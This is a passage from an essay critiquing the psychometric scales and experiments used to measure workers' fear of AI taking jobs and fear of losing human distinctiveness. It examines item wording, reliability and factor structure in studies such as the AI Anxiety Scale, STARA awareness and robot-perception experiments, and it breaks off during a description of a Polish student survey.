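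This kind of noise matters little for a national poll but a good deal for a study of whether the workers who fear AI are the ones who avoid it. Random error in a measure multiplies its correlation with any other variable by the square root of the measure's reliability. If a fear question had a reliability of 0.64, the factor would be 0.8, and a true correlation of 0.30 between fear and use would appear as 0.24 even if the researchers measured use perfectly.

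## Scales of job-replacement anxiety built from several questions

Asking several questions about the fear of job replacement and averaging the answers can give a more reliable measure than asking one. But the average measures that fear only if the questions are about job replacement, and at least half of the questions in one scale often used in research on AI anxiety are about something else.

### How psychologists build a scale

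Psychologists begin by deciding what to measure and writing items about it. In *Conceptualization and Validation of the Occupation Insecurity Scale (OCIS)*, Roll, De Witte and Wang (2023) wanted to measure the fear that automation will eliminate or greatly change a whole occupation. They held focus groups, interviewed experts, ran a pilot study, and then surveyed 1,373 employees in the United Kingdom. Early testing can show that respondents don't see a distinction that matters to the researchers. When Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, tested their items on 304 people, respondents could not tell an AI that perceives something from one that identifies it, so the researchers merged the two categories.

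The next step is factor analysis, which starts from the correlation between every pair of items. When some items correlate strongly with each other and weakly with the rest, a simple explanation is that one unobserved thing, called a factor, influences all the answers in that group. Each item has a loading, usually between 0 and 1, that shows how closely it follows the factor. Two items that follow the same factor with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. If they follow two different factors that correlate at 0.3, the items should correlate at only 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 0.17. Software estimates the loadings that come closest to reproducing all the observed correlations.

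Factor analysis can show that a scale mixes different fears even when its Cronbach's alpha is high. In the earlier example of a six-item scale with an alpha of 0.81, items about the same fear correlated at 0.6 and items about different fears at 0.3. Two factors correlated at 0.5 would produce this pattern, so a factor analysis would separate the two fears.

In an exploratory factor analysis, software groups the items into factors and the researcher decides how many factors to keep, for example by discarding any that explain no more variance than a factor drawn from random numbers would. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which items belong to which factor and tests how well that arrangement fits the responses, preferably with new respondents. In both cases the researcher names each factor by judging what its items have in common, and later users of the scale may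 rely on the name without rereading the items.

Researchers then calculate alpha for each group of items and compare the scores with other measures. Roll and colleagues checked that occupation insecurity correlated with job insecurity and career insecurity without duplicating them. They compared people in occupations expected to be secure with people in occupations expected to be insecure. They also tested whether the scale worked the same way across genders, ages and levels of seniority, and whether it was associated with burnout and engagement at work.

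### The AI Anxiety Scale

Wang and Wang developed the AI Anxiety Scale before ChatGPT existed. Respondents answer its 21 items on a seven-point scale, and a higher total means more anxiety. Wang and Wang tested it on 301 people, or about 14 per item. That is more than the common rule of thumb of five to ten, which Fan and Wang (2026) cite for their own sample in *Job Replacement Anxiety and Approach-Avoidance Job Crafting*. Jo (2026), in *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a review for psychiatrists, still names the AI Anxiety Scale as the representative tool for measuring anxiety about AI.

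The alpha for all 21 items was 0.964, which implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between items. Much of that alpha comes from the length of the scale, since six items with the same average correlation would have an alpha of only 0.88. Wang and Wang's factor analysis divided the items into four parts, called learning, job replacement, sociotechnical blindness and AI configuration.

The learning part is about anxiety over having to learn about AI or learn to use it. AI configuration is fear of humanoid machines. Sociotechnical blindness has a misleading name, because its items are about AI being misused, malfunctioning or escaping human control. The name probably comes from an argument by Johnson and Verdicchio, which Jo summarizes, that people become anxious about AI when they focus on autonomous machines and forget the humans involved. If so, it refers to a supposed cause of the fear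 rather than the fear itself.

The name "job replacement" seems clearer, but it misdescribes the six items in that part. Roll and colleagues went through them:

- Two items ask whether respondents fear that AI will take away jobs. They concern jobs in general, so they resemble Pew's question about the country more than the Boston Fed's question about one's own job.
- One item is about AI replacing humans. A respondent could take this to mean replacement at work, the loss of humanity's special standing or something out of a science-fiction film.
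- Two items are about people becoming too dependent on AI and losing their ability to reason.
- One item is about AI making society lazier.

Only two of the six items are clearly about losing jobs, and three are clearly about something else. The two job items make up less than a tenth of the full 21-item scale, so the total score is a very poor measure of fear of job replacement.

Suppose the invoice clerk, who expects software to replace him, fears only for jobs. A schoolteacher with a secure post thinks AI will destroy few jobs but is horrified by how quickly people around her have stopped thinking for themselves. Both answer on the seven-point scale:

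| Fear in the item | Clerk | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| AI taking away jobs, first item | 7 | 1 |
| AI taking away jobs, second item | 7 | 1 |
| AI replacing humans | 1 | 1 |
| Dependence and lost reasoning, first item | 1 | 7 |
| Dependence and lost reasoning, second item | 1 | 7 |
| A lazier society | 1 | 7 |
| Average, reported as job-replacement anxiety | 3 | 4 |

The teacher scores higher than the clerk on job-replacement anxiety, although she has no fear about jobs. If the clerk thinks "replacing humans" refers to work and answers 7 to that item too, his score only equals hers.

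Few real respondents answer this unevenly. Fan and Wang gave the six items to 583 employees in China and found an alpha of 0.917, which implies an average correlation of 0.65 between items, so people who worry about jobs mostly worry about dependence as well. Either half of the items would therefore rank people in a similar order. But the correlation could also mean that all six items measure a general unease about AI, in which case "job-replacement anxiety" is the wrong name for the score. Some people may also readily agree with any statement that begins with being afraid, which would raise the correlation.

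Fan and Wang's results suggest that a cautious temperament explains part of the score. Job-replacement anxiety correlated at 0.70 with prevention focus, a tendency to concentrate on security and avoiding losses, which they measured two weeks later. The two measures therefore shared about half of their variation. Fan and Wang argue that the anxiety is a response to a specific threat while prevention focus is a broader orientation, and the overlap was below their limit for treating the measures as distinct. Still, it is higher than one would expect if the scale mainly reflected the danger to particular jobs.

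They chose the job-replacement part over the full scale because they wanted the dimension most directly related to job security. That is a good reason, but they describe this part as concern about the stability of one's job, occupational identity and income, and the six items don't mention most of that. Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Born to Fear the Machine?*, a study of Chinese twins, describe the same part as the negative effects of AI agents "on business life", which doesn't match the items either. Jo lists worries about dependence on AI under sociotechnical blindness, although the items on dependence are in the job-replacement part.

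Combining fear of unemployment and worry about depending on AI in one score is a particular problem for research on whether frightened workers avoid AI. Someone who uses a chatbot every day has more reason to worry about depending on it than someone who has never used one, so regular users could score higher on job-replacement anxiety without being any more afraid for their jobs. Fan and Wang's respondents averaged 3.55 out of 5, and about 62 percent of them used AI at least several times a week. The average doesn't show how much of their anxiety was fear of unemployment.

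Other scales also mix job replacement with other concerns. According to Roll and colleagues, the "techno-insecurity" part of a well-known questionnaire on technostress (stress from using information technology) has five items. One is about new technology threatening job security, one is about constantly updating skills to avoid replacement, and three are about colleagues, such as feeling threatened by those with better technical skills. Kieslich and colleagues criticize Liang and Lee's four-item scale on the fear of robots and AI. One of its items is about robots replacing workers, and the others are about AI in general, machines that make their own decisions, and people who trust AI to do work.

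### Nine kinds of AI anxiety

Worry about job replacement did prove distinct from other worries in a larger study. For *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, Uğur and Dursun (2025) combined items from several existing scales into a 63-item questionnaire and gave it to 1,151 adults between July and October 2024. They ran an exploratory factor analysis on 806 of the respondents and a confirmatory one on the remaining 345.

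The analysis produced nine factors. Seven are anxieties or suspicions: general AI anxiety, discomfort when interacting with AI, technophobia, technoparanoia (suspicion that AI serves surveillance or control), job-replacement anxiety, fear that AI will revolt against humans, and sociotechnical blindness. The other two are confidence in using technology and willingness to learn about AI. Willingness to learn had the highest average of the nine, at 4.03 out of 5.

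The six job-replacement items formed a separate factor, and none loaded above 0.30 on any other factor. The strongest correlation Uğur and Dursun highlight between job-replacement anxiety and another part of the scale was 0.42, with fear of an AI revolt, so the two shared about 17 percent of their variation. When they used several of the scale's other parts to predict general AI anxiety, job replacement had a standardized coefficient of 0.14, compared with 0.35 for technoparanoia and 0.36 for sociotechnical blindness. Job-replacement anxiety averaged 2.88, just below the midpoint of the response scale, while general AI anxiety averaged 3.70. People can evidently be uneasy about AI without especially fearing that it will take jobs, so a general AI anxiety score is a poor substitute for asking about job replacement.

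The job-replacement part was also the least consistent of the nine. Its alpha of 0.81 implies an average correlation of about 0.42 between items. The small number of items can't explain the lower alpha, because the two shortest parts, with three and four items, both had alphas above 0.95. Respondents may have treated jobs, dependence and laziness as separate matters, or differences in wording or translation may have made their answers less consistent.

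Some of the study's figures are hard to reconcile. Uğur and Dursun trace 40 of their 63 items wholly or partly to Wang and Wang, whose scale has only 21. They also report a preliminary test of whether the items correlate at all, which has one degree of freedom for each pair of items. The 190 degrees of freedom they report fit an analysis of 20 items, whereas 63 items would give 1,953. Still, their finding that job replacement is separate from the rest is believable, because Wang and Wang had already separated it from three other parts in an analysis of different respondents. The averages are less trustworthy as a measure of workers' fears, because 51 percent of the respondents did not have a job.

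### Threats of AI and STARA awareness

The Threats of AI scale groups its twelve items by what AI does, rather than by what people fear, as Wang and Wang's scale does. Three items cover each of four functions: recognizing something, predicting how it will develop, recommending an action and deciding on one. Each item is a sentence with blanks that researchers fill in for the field they are studying, and respondents rate how threatening they find the AI application it describes. Kieslich and colleagues wrote versions for lending, hiring and medical treatment, and randomly assigned each of 891 members of a German online panel to one of them.

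None of the twelve items is about losing a job, even in the hiring version, where the AI assesses or selects applicants. Respondents found AI most threatening when it made the hiring decision, rating it 4.4 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 3.2 when it only recommended whom to hire. They weren't asked what the threat was, so an applicant may have been thinking of an unfair rejection and a recruiter of her own dismissal. But an item that refers only to "AI" can't capture the distinction between recommending and deciding. The translator might be calm about software that suggests a wording and alarmed about software that delivers the finished text to the client, but she couldn't express this on the AI Anxiety Scale.

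An older scale comes closest to measuring fear for one's own job. In *Smart Technology, Artificial Intelligence, Robotics, and Algorithms (STARA)*, Brougham and Haar (2017) measured how far employees feel that such technology could replace them, and named the measure after the four technologies' initials. They adapted its four items from an existing measure of job insecurity and tested them on 120 service workers in New Zealand. In one item, which Roll and colleagues quote, respondents say they are "personally worried about my future in my organisation due to STARA replacing employees". This item combines worry, the respondent's own future and replacement by technology, which none of the six items in the AI Anxiety Scale does.

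The name "STARA awareness" suggests that the scale measures knowledge, and Brougham and Haar define this awareness as how likely employees think these technologies are to affect their careers. The item quoted above, however, measures worry.

Roll and colleagues object that Brougham and Haar showed their measure of STARA awareness to be reliable but not valid, which is a serious criticism. They also object that STARA awareness is probably just job insecurity under a new name. This seems to me less damaging than they suggest, at least for research on the fear of job replacement, because the item names a cause that ordinary job-insecurity items leave out. But respondents may not pay attention to the cause. Someone whose firm is losing money might agree because "worried about my future in my organisation" describes them. Researchers could check by giving the same people an ordinary job-insecurity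 scale and seeing whether STARA awareness predicts anything beyond it.

Roll and colleagues' own scale measures insecurity about an occupation rather than a particular job. A food server who loses a job at one restaurant can apply to another, but not if restaurants in general stop hiring servers. The scale separates global occupation insecurity, the fear that the occupation will vanish, from content occupation insecurity, the concern that its tasks will change significantly. The clerk would score high on the first and the translator on the second, but the job-replacement part of the AI Anxiety Scale can't distinguish between them.

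### Changing a word

Many researchers adapt an older scale to generative AI by replacing "technology", "robots" or "AI" with the name of the newer tool, assuming that a validated scale stays valid when its subject changes. Kieslich and colleagues' study is a fair test of this assumption because its three groups answered the same sentences with some words changed.

The scale's twelve items formed the same four factors in lending, hiring and medicine, and their loadings narrowly passed the test for being treated as equal across the three fields. For eleven of the items, people who felt equally threatened gave about the same answer whichever field they were asked about. These results give some support for using the scale to identify which respondents feel more threatened than others.

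On average, respondents rated AI that predicts 1.4 points more threatening in hiring than in medicine on the five-point scale. The gap was 1.3 points for AI that recognizes, 0.9 for AI that recommends and about 0.5 for AI that decides. Respondents were presumably reacting to real differences between the fields, as the researchers intended. But an average from a scale about robots can't serve as a baseline for a scale about chatbots, and a difference between the two doesn't show that fear has grown.

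The change also affected some items much more than others. Replacing "AI" with "generative AI" in the job-replacement part of the AI Anxiety Scale would probably do the same. It is easy to imagine becoming dependent on a chatbot and losing the habit of reasoning, and many people have seen this in themselves. Scores on the items about dependence and laziness could rise by a point while scores on the two items about jobs barely changed, and the researcher would report an increase in job-replacement anxiety. The substitution makes little sense in the configuration part, because its items are about humanoid machines and a text generator has no body.

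Keeping the old word, "AI", doesn't solve the problem, because it means different things to different people. Kieslich and colleagues cite a survey in which a quarter of British respondents conflated AI with robots. Identical wording can also work differently across settings. After the threat items, respondents in Kieslich and colleagues' own study rated how afraid, frightened and anxious they felt. These three unchanged words were less consistent across the groups than the twelve sentences whose blanks had been changed, mainly because of "afraid".

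In practice, researchers often change much more than one word. Uğur and Dursun describe their borrowed items as "minimally reworded", but their example of a sociotechnical blindness item is that people often overlook the consequences of AI for society. This is an observation about other people, not a fear of malfunction or misuse. Uğur and Dursun seem to have taken the puzzling name literally. They also changed the learning part of Wang and Wang's scale from anxiety about learning to willingness to learn, so a high score now means nearly the opposite. Their example of a job-replacement item, that AI "will lead to widespread job losses", is a forecast that someone could make without any anxiety.

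The STARA awareness measure has changed in a similar way. *The impact of perceived algorithmic management on employees' physical and mental health* uses four items based on Brougham and Haar's measure, but calls the result workplace AI replacement anxiety and extends it to cover skills losing value and limited career prospects. *AI in medical education* uses seven adapted items to measure whether medical students, who have not yet entered the profession, believe that technology could replace them in their future careers. The translator might well score high on the four-item version because her skills have lost value, but only modestly on the original. Studies that cite the same source for their questions may therefore get different results because they asked about different things.

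Rewording has advantages too. Gnambs et al. (2025) argue that questions about AI in a specific setting can help respondents think concretely, and a singer or a doctor may find a question about their own work easier to answer than one about jobs in general. It helps when researchers say what they have changed. *Is employment anxiety among vocal music students associated with AI replacement concerns?* uses 14 items from a 20-item Chinese version of the AI Anxiety Scale, including five on work replacement, to keep the questionnaire short. The paper states that these 14 items are not the complete validated instrument, though their alpha was 0.937.

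Researchers can also repeat the checks on the new version. Fan and Wang had the items translated into Chinese and back into English, tried the questionnaire on 70 people, and ran a new confirmatory factor analysis, in which every item loaded above 0.6. This is good evidence that the six job-replacement items still belonged together after translation. But the analysis could not detect that half of them are about dependence and laziness, because those items had been part of the factor since Wang and Wang named it.

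## Questions about losing what makes humans distinctive

Only one item in the AI Anxiety Scale, the ambiguous one about AI replacing humans, might measure the fear of losing human distinctiveness. Researchers who want to measure this fear borrow much of their wording from psychology experiments in the 2010s on why people dislike robots that look or behave too much like humans. The statements used in those experiments suit a photograph of an android better than a chatbot, and most are not about whether the respondent is afraid.

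### Robots that look, perform and decide like people

Ferrari and colleagues ran two studies in Italy using photographs of three kinds of robot. Some were plainly machines, such as a snake-like robot and a four-legged Toshiba model from the Fukushima nuclear plant. Others were humanoids, which have a human shape but visible mechanical parts. The rest were androids, which look human enough to pass for a person in a picture.

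In the first study, 182 adults each saw one robot and rated four statements about it from 1 to 7. The statements were that the robot "seems to lessen the value of human existence", that it could damage relations between people, that someone could easily use it for evil, and that it will soon control humans. The researchers call the average of the four ratings damage to humans and their identity. As they predicted, it was highest for androids (3.23), followed by humanoids (2.62) and mechanical robots (2.19). But 4 on this scale means neither agreeing nor disagreeing, so even the people who saw androids leaned towards disagreement on average.

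Only the statement about the value of human existence is clearly about what it means to be human. The one about evil uses would also be true of ordinary tools, such as a kitchen knife. Ferrari and colleagues acknowledge that the score mixes different fears. They took the statements from a Japanese questionnaire, which its developers based on the spontaneous comments of 900 people who watched videos of robots. Those comments ranged from evil uses to human identity, so the mixture may accurately reflect how people talk about robots, even though it measures any one fear poorly.

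The second study asked about distinctiveness more directly. Fifty-one psychology students, 49 of them women, saw all three kinds of robot and rated how much each kind "blurs the boundaries between human beings and machines", makes the differences seem flimsy, and makes them wonder what the differences are. Androids averaged 4.47, humanoids 2.72 and mechanical robots 1.73. Ferrari and colleagues adapted these statements from research on impostors, in which gay respondents judged whether a straight person who claims to be gay blurs the line between the two groups.

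Androids also scored highest for damage in the second study, and perceived blurring statistically accounted for part of the difference. This fits the theory that people resent androids for making humans less distinct. However, the students rated blurring and damage in the same session, and a general dislike of androids could have raised both ratings. The first study has a similar weakness. Resemblance to humans accounted for the differences in damage, but one of the three statements used to measure resemblance was that the robot looks "too much like a human", which is already a complaint.

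Müller, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *I, Robot*, repeated the second study three times with a total of 182 students at Radboud University in the Netherlands and found the same basic pattern. Each time, perceived blurring accounted for the differences in damage between kinds of robot. Most participants were again women of about 19, so the replications are stronger evidence about psychology students than about workers.

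Yogeeswaran and colleagues varied the robots' ability as well as their appearance. Their 311 American participants watched a four-minute film, made to look like a documentary, about advances in robotics. Some viewers saw an interview with an android that looks like its engineer, and others saw an interview with NAO, a humanoid robot that is clearly a machine. Half of the viewers heard that the new generation of robots could beat people at weight-lifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving, while the other half heard only that the robots could do these things.

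Afterwards the participants rated five statements on each kind of threat from 1 to 7. One statement on identity threat was that advances in robotics are "challenging the very essence of what it means to be human". One on realistic threat was that the growing use of robots is causing more job losses.

| Robot interviewed | What viewers heard about its ability | Identity threat | Realistic threat |
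|---|---|---|---|
| Android | beats people | 4.56 | 4.88 |
| Android | can do the same tasks | 3.87 | 4.33 |
| Humanoid | beats people | 3.65 | 4.25 |
| Humanoid | can do the same tasks | 3.74 | 4.49 |

The claim that robots outperform people raised both realistic and identity threat among participants who saw the android. It raised neither among those who saw the humanoid, and the small differences in the bottom two rows are within chance. This fits the idea that identity threat comes from resemblance, since a machine that looks like a machine can apparently outperform people without making them feel less special. But realistic threat followed almost the same pattern, so this experiment gives little evidence that the two fears have different causes.

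Without the claim that robots outperform people, the android was no more threatening than the humanoid, which is hard to reconcile with the Italian results. The difference may lie in the questions, since someone can find one android disturbing without thinking worse of robotics. Ferrari and colleagues asked about the robot in the picture, while Yogeeswaran and colleagues asked about robots in general.

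In *Can we control it?*, three of the same researchers, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), showed people in the United States a video of robots doing various tasks. They told some viewers that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and told others that the robots could only follow commands. Viewers who were told the robots were autonomous rated robots in general as a greater realistic threat and a greater identity threat, and were more opposed to robotics research.

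This experiment is the least informative of the three about human distinctiveness, because a machine that can ignore orders is alarming for reasons unrelated to uniqueness. Most people would also be alarmed by a car that could ignore its steering wheel. The results are consistent with this explanation, since realistic threat often accounted for more of the opposition to robots than identity threat did.

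### From androids to chatbots

The robot experiments don't settle whether a chatbot, which has no body but writes the way people do, is humanlike enough for its superior ability to be threatening. If the threat depends on a human face, office software should leave identity threat unchanged, as NAO did. But if any humanlike quality is enough, a program that writes a good letter of condolence might have the same effect as the android.

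The statements also differ in how easily they can be adapted to generative AI. Those of Yogeeswaran and colleagues refer to a whole technology, so a researcher can replace "robotics" with "generative AI" and the sentence still makes sense. Those of Ferrari and colleagues refer to a particular machine in front of the respondent, and their reliability depended on the machine. For the three statements about blurring, Cronbach's alpha was 0.83 when students rated androids, 0.62 for humanoids and only 0.36 for mechanical robots. Hardly anybody thought that a robot on wheels blurs the line between humans and machines, so most of the small differences between people's answers were noise.

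The same might happen with generative AI. Workers who see it as a tool would all answer near the bottom of the scale, and the score would be reliable only for those who already see it as something like a person. Müller and colleagues got alphas above 0.94 for every kind of robot with the same three statements, but their participants rated four robots of each kind separately, and the extra answers may have made the scores more reliable. A survey that asks only once about "generative AI" would not collect those extra answers.

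### A scale for belief in human uniqueness

Some people resist humanlike machines more than others, whatever the machine looks like. To measure this tendency, Giger, Piçarra and colleagues (2024), in *Development of the Beliefs in Human Nature Uniqueness Scale*, wrote six statements that all begin "Even if ultrasophisticated, a robot". According to the statements, such a robot will never be considered a human being, feel the same emotions as humans, use language in the same way as humans, have consciousness or have morality, and will always be a mechanical imitation. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (totally disagree) to 7 (totally agree). The researchers tested the scale in seven studies with 1,044 Portuguese participants, recruited by asking people to pass the survey on to friends and acquaintances.

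They later dropped the statement that a robot will never be considered a human being, partly because it overlapped with the one about mechanical imitation. The dropped statement also had the highest average in the first study, 6.58, which left little room for differences between people. The five remaining statements measure one thing fairly consistently. That consistency is somewhat inflated, because the statements open with the same words and are all worded in the same direction, so people who tend to agree with any questionnaire statement will score high.

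The scale's name is broader than its content, because its statements compare humans only with robots. Someone who thinks dolphins are conscious and apes have morality could still answer 7 to all of them. This is an advantage for research on AI, where the comparison with machines is the one that matters.

The statement about language had the lowest average in both of the first two studies, 4.48 and 4.26, and the widest spread of answers. Giger and colleagues submitted the paper in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, so many of their respondents had probably never talked with a chatbot. If people now find the language statement harder to agree with, the total score will fall even if nobody has changed their mind about consciousness or morality. Kaplan's example of chess illustrates the same problem.

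Scores on the scale correlated with attitudes as its developers expected. People with higher scores had more negative attitudes to robots with human traits (an absolute correlation of 0.50) and, less strongly, to interacting with robots at all (0.34). They were also somewhat more religious and less fond of science fiction. Giger, Piçarra and colleagues (2025) have since given the scale to 117 people before showing them a video of a robot and asking whether they would intend to work with it. This study is closer to the workplace, but it still concerns physical robots.

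### Belief, forecast and fear

To fear losing something, a person has to think they have it, think they could lose it, and mind losing it. The uniqueness scale covers only the first two. Believing that humans have something unique raises the score, while believing that they could lose it lowers the score. A respondent who sincerely gives every statement a 7 thinks the loss can't happen, so she should have no reason to fear it. Someone who gives every statement a 1 expects machines to acquire everything on the list, but she may dread this or welcome it. So a researcher can't treat either a high or a low score as fear.

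Some people's belief in human uniqueness may survive any technical progress. In *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) showed 201 people the same photograph of a woman who worked in a health shop, and told some of them that she was a robot "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way". Participants then rated, from 0 to 10, the extent to which she had consciousness, a soul, empathy and the ability to experience meaning. The average rating was 7.01 for the supposed human and 1.72 for the supposed robot. The low ratings were associated with the view that a robot is not a living being. A belief based on that view won't weaken as chatbots improve, because writing better won't make a chatbot a living organism.

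Giger and colleagues measured belief in human uniqueness and something close to fear in the same 60 people. Participants filled in the uniqueness scale, watched a video of either a mechanical or a very humanlike robot, and rated how much anger, disgust, fear, horror and threat they felt, from 1 (not at all) to 7. On average, they were fairly sure of human uniqueness (5.17) and felt little unpleasant emotion (2.43).

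Within the group, however, stronger belief did not go with less fear. Among the 30 people who watched the humanlike robot, those with stronger belief felt more of the unpleasant emotions, with a correlation of 0.49. Among the 30 who watched the mechanical one, the correlation was 0.15. The samples are tiny, so the true value behind the 0.49 could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.16 and 0.72, and the gap between the two correlations is within chance. Still, the direction is the opposite of what one would expect if certainty simply removed the fear. The video can't have caused the strong beliefs, because people stated them before watching it. Perhaps the people who insist that robots will never be like us are often the ones who care most about the difference, or some of them insist because the idea of humanlike robots already bothers them.

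The translator's case suggests that the relation between belief in human uniqueness and fear may not be a straight line. While she was sure that only a person could translate a joke, she had nothing to fear. She became afraid as the machine drafts improved and she began to doubt this. Now that she has given up the belief, she may feel something more like grief, or she may have got used to the change. If many people follow this course, fear is highest in the middle of the uniqueness scale and low at both ends. A correlation coefficient, which measures only how closely two things follow a straight line, could then be near zero even though belief and fear are closely connected.

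I sorted the statements in these studies into beliefs about what humans and machines are or can be, forecasts of what machines will do, and reports of feelings. The last column describes a person who could agree with the statement without being afraid.

| Statement or question | Source | Kind | Who could agree calmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot will never have consciousness | Giger and colleagues | Belief | Someone who thinks consciousness needs a living body |
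| Robots will always count for less than humans, morally | De Freitas and colleagues | Belief | Almost anyone who owns a vacuum cleaner |
| This type of robot blurs the boundary between humans and machines | Ferrari and colleagues | Belief about the present | The engineer who built it |
| The robot will soon control humans | Ferrari and colleagues | Forecast | Someone who expects machines to govern better |
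| Advances in robotics are threatening to human uniqueness | Yogeeswaran and colleagues | Forecast, in alarmed words | Someone who never thought humans were unique |
| How much fear, horror or threat did you feel? | Giger and colleagues | Fear | Nobody |

The statement about threats to human uniqueness is the hardest to classify. The word "threatening" implies a bad outcome, so most people who agree are probably at least uneasy. But the statement is about robotics, not the respondent, and a person can agree with it calmly. Giger and colleagues credit this item to Ferrari and colleagues, although it comes from the experiment with the android and NAO. Anyone comparing results across studies has to check where the wording originated.

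The question about fear and horror, by contrast, measures a feeling but not what the feeling is about. A person who recoils from an android may be afraid that it will attack them. Brougham and Haar's item on smart technology specifies both the feeling and its object, but no item in the table does this for human distinctiveness.

### Robots with minds

If the two fears are separate, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. De Freitas and colleagues appear to have found a way to do this in another experiment. They randomly assigned 200 people to watch a professor argue either that robots could have a conscious mind or that they could not. To reinforce the argument, they then had participants write down why it was likely to be true. The videos had the intended effect, with agreement that robots could eventually have minds averaging 6.36 out of 10 after the video in favour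 and 3.02 after the video against.

Everyone then saw a picture of the same humanoid robot, Erica, with a text about robots as staff in shops, restaurants and hotels, and rated it from 0 to 10.

| Rating | After "robots cannot have minds" | After "robots can have minds" | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to human distinctiveness | 4.08 | 5.06 | .016 |
| Threat to human jobs | 6.35 | 6.09 | .526 |
| Threat to human safety | 4.33 | 4.21 | .767 |
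| Comfort in a shop with such a robot | 3.88 | 5.11 | .002 |

The perceived threat to distinctiveness rose by about a point, while the perceived threat to jobs hardly moved. This makes sense because a robot's threat to a shop assistant's job depends on what it can do, and both groups saw the same robot with the same description. The threat to human distinctiveness, however, depends partly on whether the robot has a mind.

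A significant change in one rating and an insignificant change in another do not by themselves show that the two changes differ. One rating rose by 0.98 and the other fell by 0.26, a difference of 1.24 points. By a rough calculation from the published figures, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 3 percent of the time if people's answers to the two questions were unrelated. If people who gave a high rating on one question tended to do so on the other, as they did in the experiment with the android and NAO, the evidence that the changes differ is stronger.

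It is less clear that the score that changed measures fear. Participants rated how much the robot seemed to "blur the line between humans and machines", which De Freitas and colleagues count as a threat to distinctiveness. The table of items above lists this as a belief about the present. People who have just written a paragraph on why robots could be conscious will almost inevitably conclude that the line is blurrier. They were also more comfortable with the robot and more willing to have it as a companion (3.50 against 1.87), which would be surprising if they were frightened. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people like robots with minds enough to put up with the threat. A simpler reading is that many participants noticed the blurring and didn't mind it.

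Earlier studies with photographs had not found such a clear effect of perceived mind. Ferrari and colleagues found that a robot's apparent ability to feel things such as pain and joy did not account for how damaging people thought it was. Müller and colleagues found that the perceived ability to feel, or to think and plan, accounted for differences in blurring in one of six comparisons in one study and three of six in the next. The effect was probably weaker because people see little mind in a photograph of a robot. In the first Italian study, even androids averaged only 2.39 out of 7 for the ability to feel, while the professor's videos produced a gap of more than three points out of ten.

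The experiment therefore supports asking about jobs and distinctiveness separately, because answers about distinctiveness changed while answers about jobs did not. It does not show that the fear of losing human distinctiveness rose. None of the robot experiments produced the reverse, in which only the answers about jobs change. The invoice clerk would be an example of that.

### What worker polls can add

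General polls of workers reach the people whom the robot experiments missed, but they provide much less evidence about this fear. Gallup, the Boston Fed and SHRM ask about obsolete, lost or eliminated jobs. The poll questions closest to human distinctiveness are about losing skills or work becoming worse in itself.

Most workers in the ETS survey reported a fear of becoming obsolete for lack of skills. This fear is at least about the worker's own abilities, but it compares them with what employers want, and training would relieve it. The translator's skills are as good as ever, and a course in prompting would not restore her sense that her work takes a person. ETS sells tests of people's skills and gains when workers worry about proving theirs. That doesn't make the figure wrong, but it probably helps explain why the survey asked about missing skills and not about anything a test can't certify.

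The Ipsos answer that AI makes one's job less fulfilling or satisfying comes closer. Ipsos ran the survey for Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive economic-policy group, which may be why it offered answers about the quality of work. The 12 percent who chose this answer could be too low a figure for the translator's predicament, because respondents had to choose one effect. If she truthfully answered that AI helps with some of her tasks, the survey would not record that it has also made her job less satisfying. The figure could also be too high, since a job can become less fulfilling for other reasons, such as software setting the pace or extra checking.

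A question about a "less human" workplace would have the same problem. A nurse might agree because she now talks to patients through a screen, and a call-centre worker might agree because a program times his breaks. Both would be complaining about how people are treated at work, and neither would necessarily doubt that humans are special.

Questions about lost skills and creativity raise a further difficulty, because humans can become less distinctive either when machines get better at what people do or when people get worse at it. The robot experiments deal only with machines getting better. A worker who fears that AI will make people less creative is worried about people getting worse, and may be certain that no machine can create anything. That worker would have a top score for belief in human uniqueness and still be afraid, because it is even more important to keep using an ability that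 only humans have.

The AI Anxiety Scale's items on dependence, lost reasoning and laziness measure the worry that AI erodes human abilities better than anything in the polls. They don't measure the other half of the fear, which is about losing standing, because a person can reason as well as ever and still feel diminished by a machine that reasons better.

A poll could measure the fear of losing what makes humans distinctive with one more question. The Boston Fed's statement about losing one's job to AI could be followed by another, such as "I am worried that AI is taking away what makes people special", with the same five answers. Pollsters would have to test it first, because some respondents would take "people" to mean their own profession. Others, who have never thought of humanity as a group with something to protect, might agree just because they dislike AI.

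## Studies that ask about both fears and about the use of AI

Sikorski and colleagues gave Polish students a questionnaire with one statement they label as the fear of losing one's job, another they label as the fear of losing one's unique position as a human, and a question about how often the student uses generative AI. The answers could show which fear, if either, is associated with using AI less, but neither statement is in the scale that the researchers compared with use.

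Between early February and mid-March 2025, the researchers collected 316 responses by showing a QR code before classes, posting in student groups on Facebook and LinkedIn, and sending university emails. After removing non-students and anyone over 31, they had 296 students aged 18 to 30 from 24 institutions. More than a third (114) studied psychology or cognitive science.

### Eight statements about generative AI at work

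Sikorski and colleagues wanted a short scale of attitudes towards generative AI as a colleague, which they called AGAWA (Attitudes to Generative AI as Work Associate). The students rated eight statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the researchers kept four of them.

| Statement | Content | Kept in AGAWA |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Companies that use generative AI will soon have an edge over the others | yes |
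| S2 | Companies should use it as much as the law allows | yes |
| S3 | It "does not pose a threat to my future job" | no |
| S4 | It will be a support in my own work | yes |
| S5 | "I am not worried" that it "might soon replace knowledge workers entirely" | no |
| S6 | It "will not surpass human intellectual abilities within my lifetime" | no |
| S7 | I have no moral objection to using it as help at work | yes |
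| S8 | I could explain to someone how it works | no |

They connect S5 with the fear of losing one's job. S5 is about knowledge workers in general, so a student who plans to become a physiotherapist can worry about office workers without worrying about herself. It is also about AI replacing all of them soon, so someone who expects AI to replace half of them over the next ten years could truthfully report no worry. S3 is about the student's own future job, but it mentions neither worry nor replacement, and a student might see lower pay or duller tasks as the threat.

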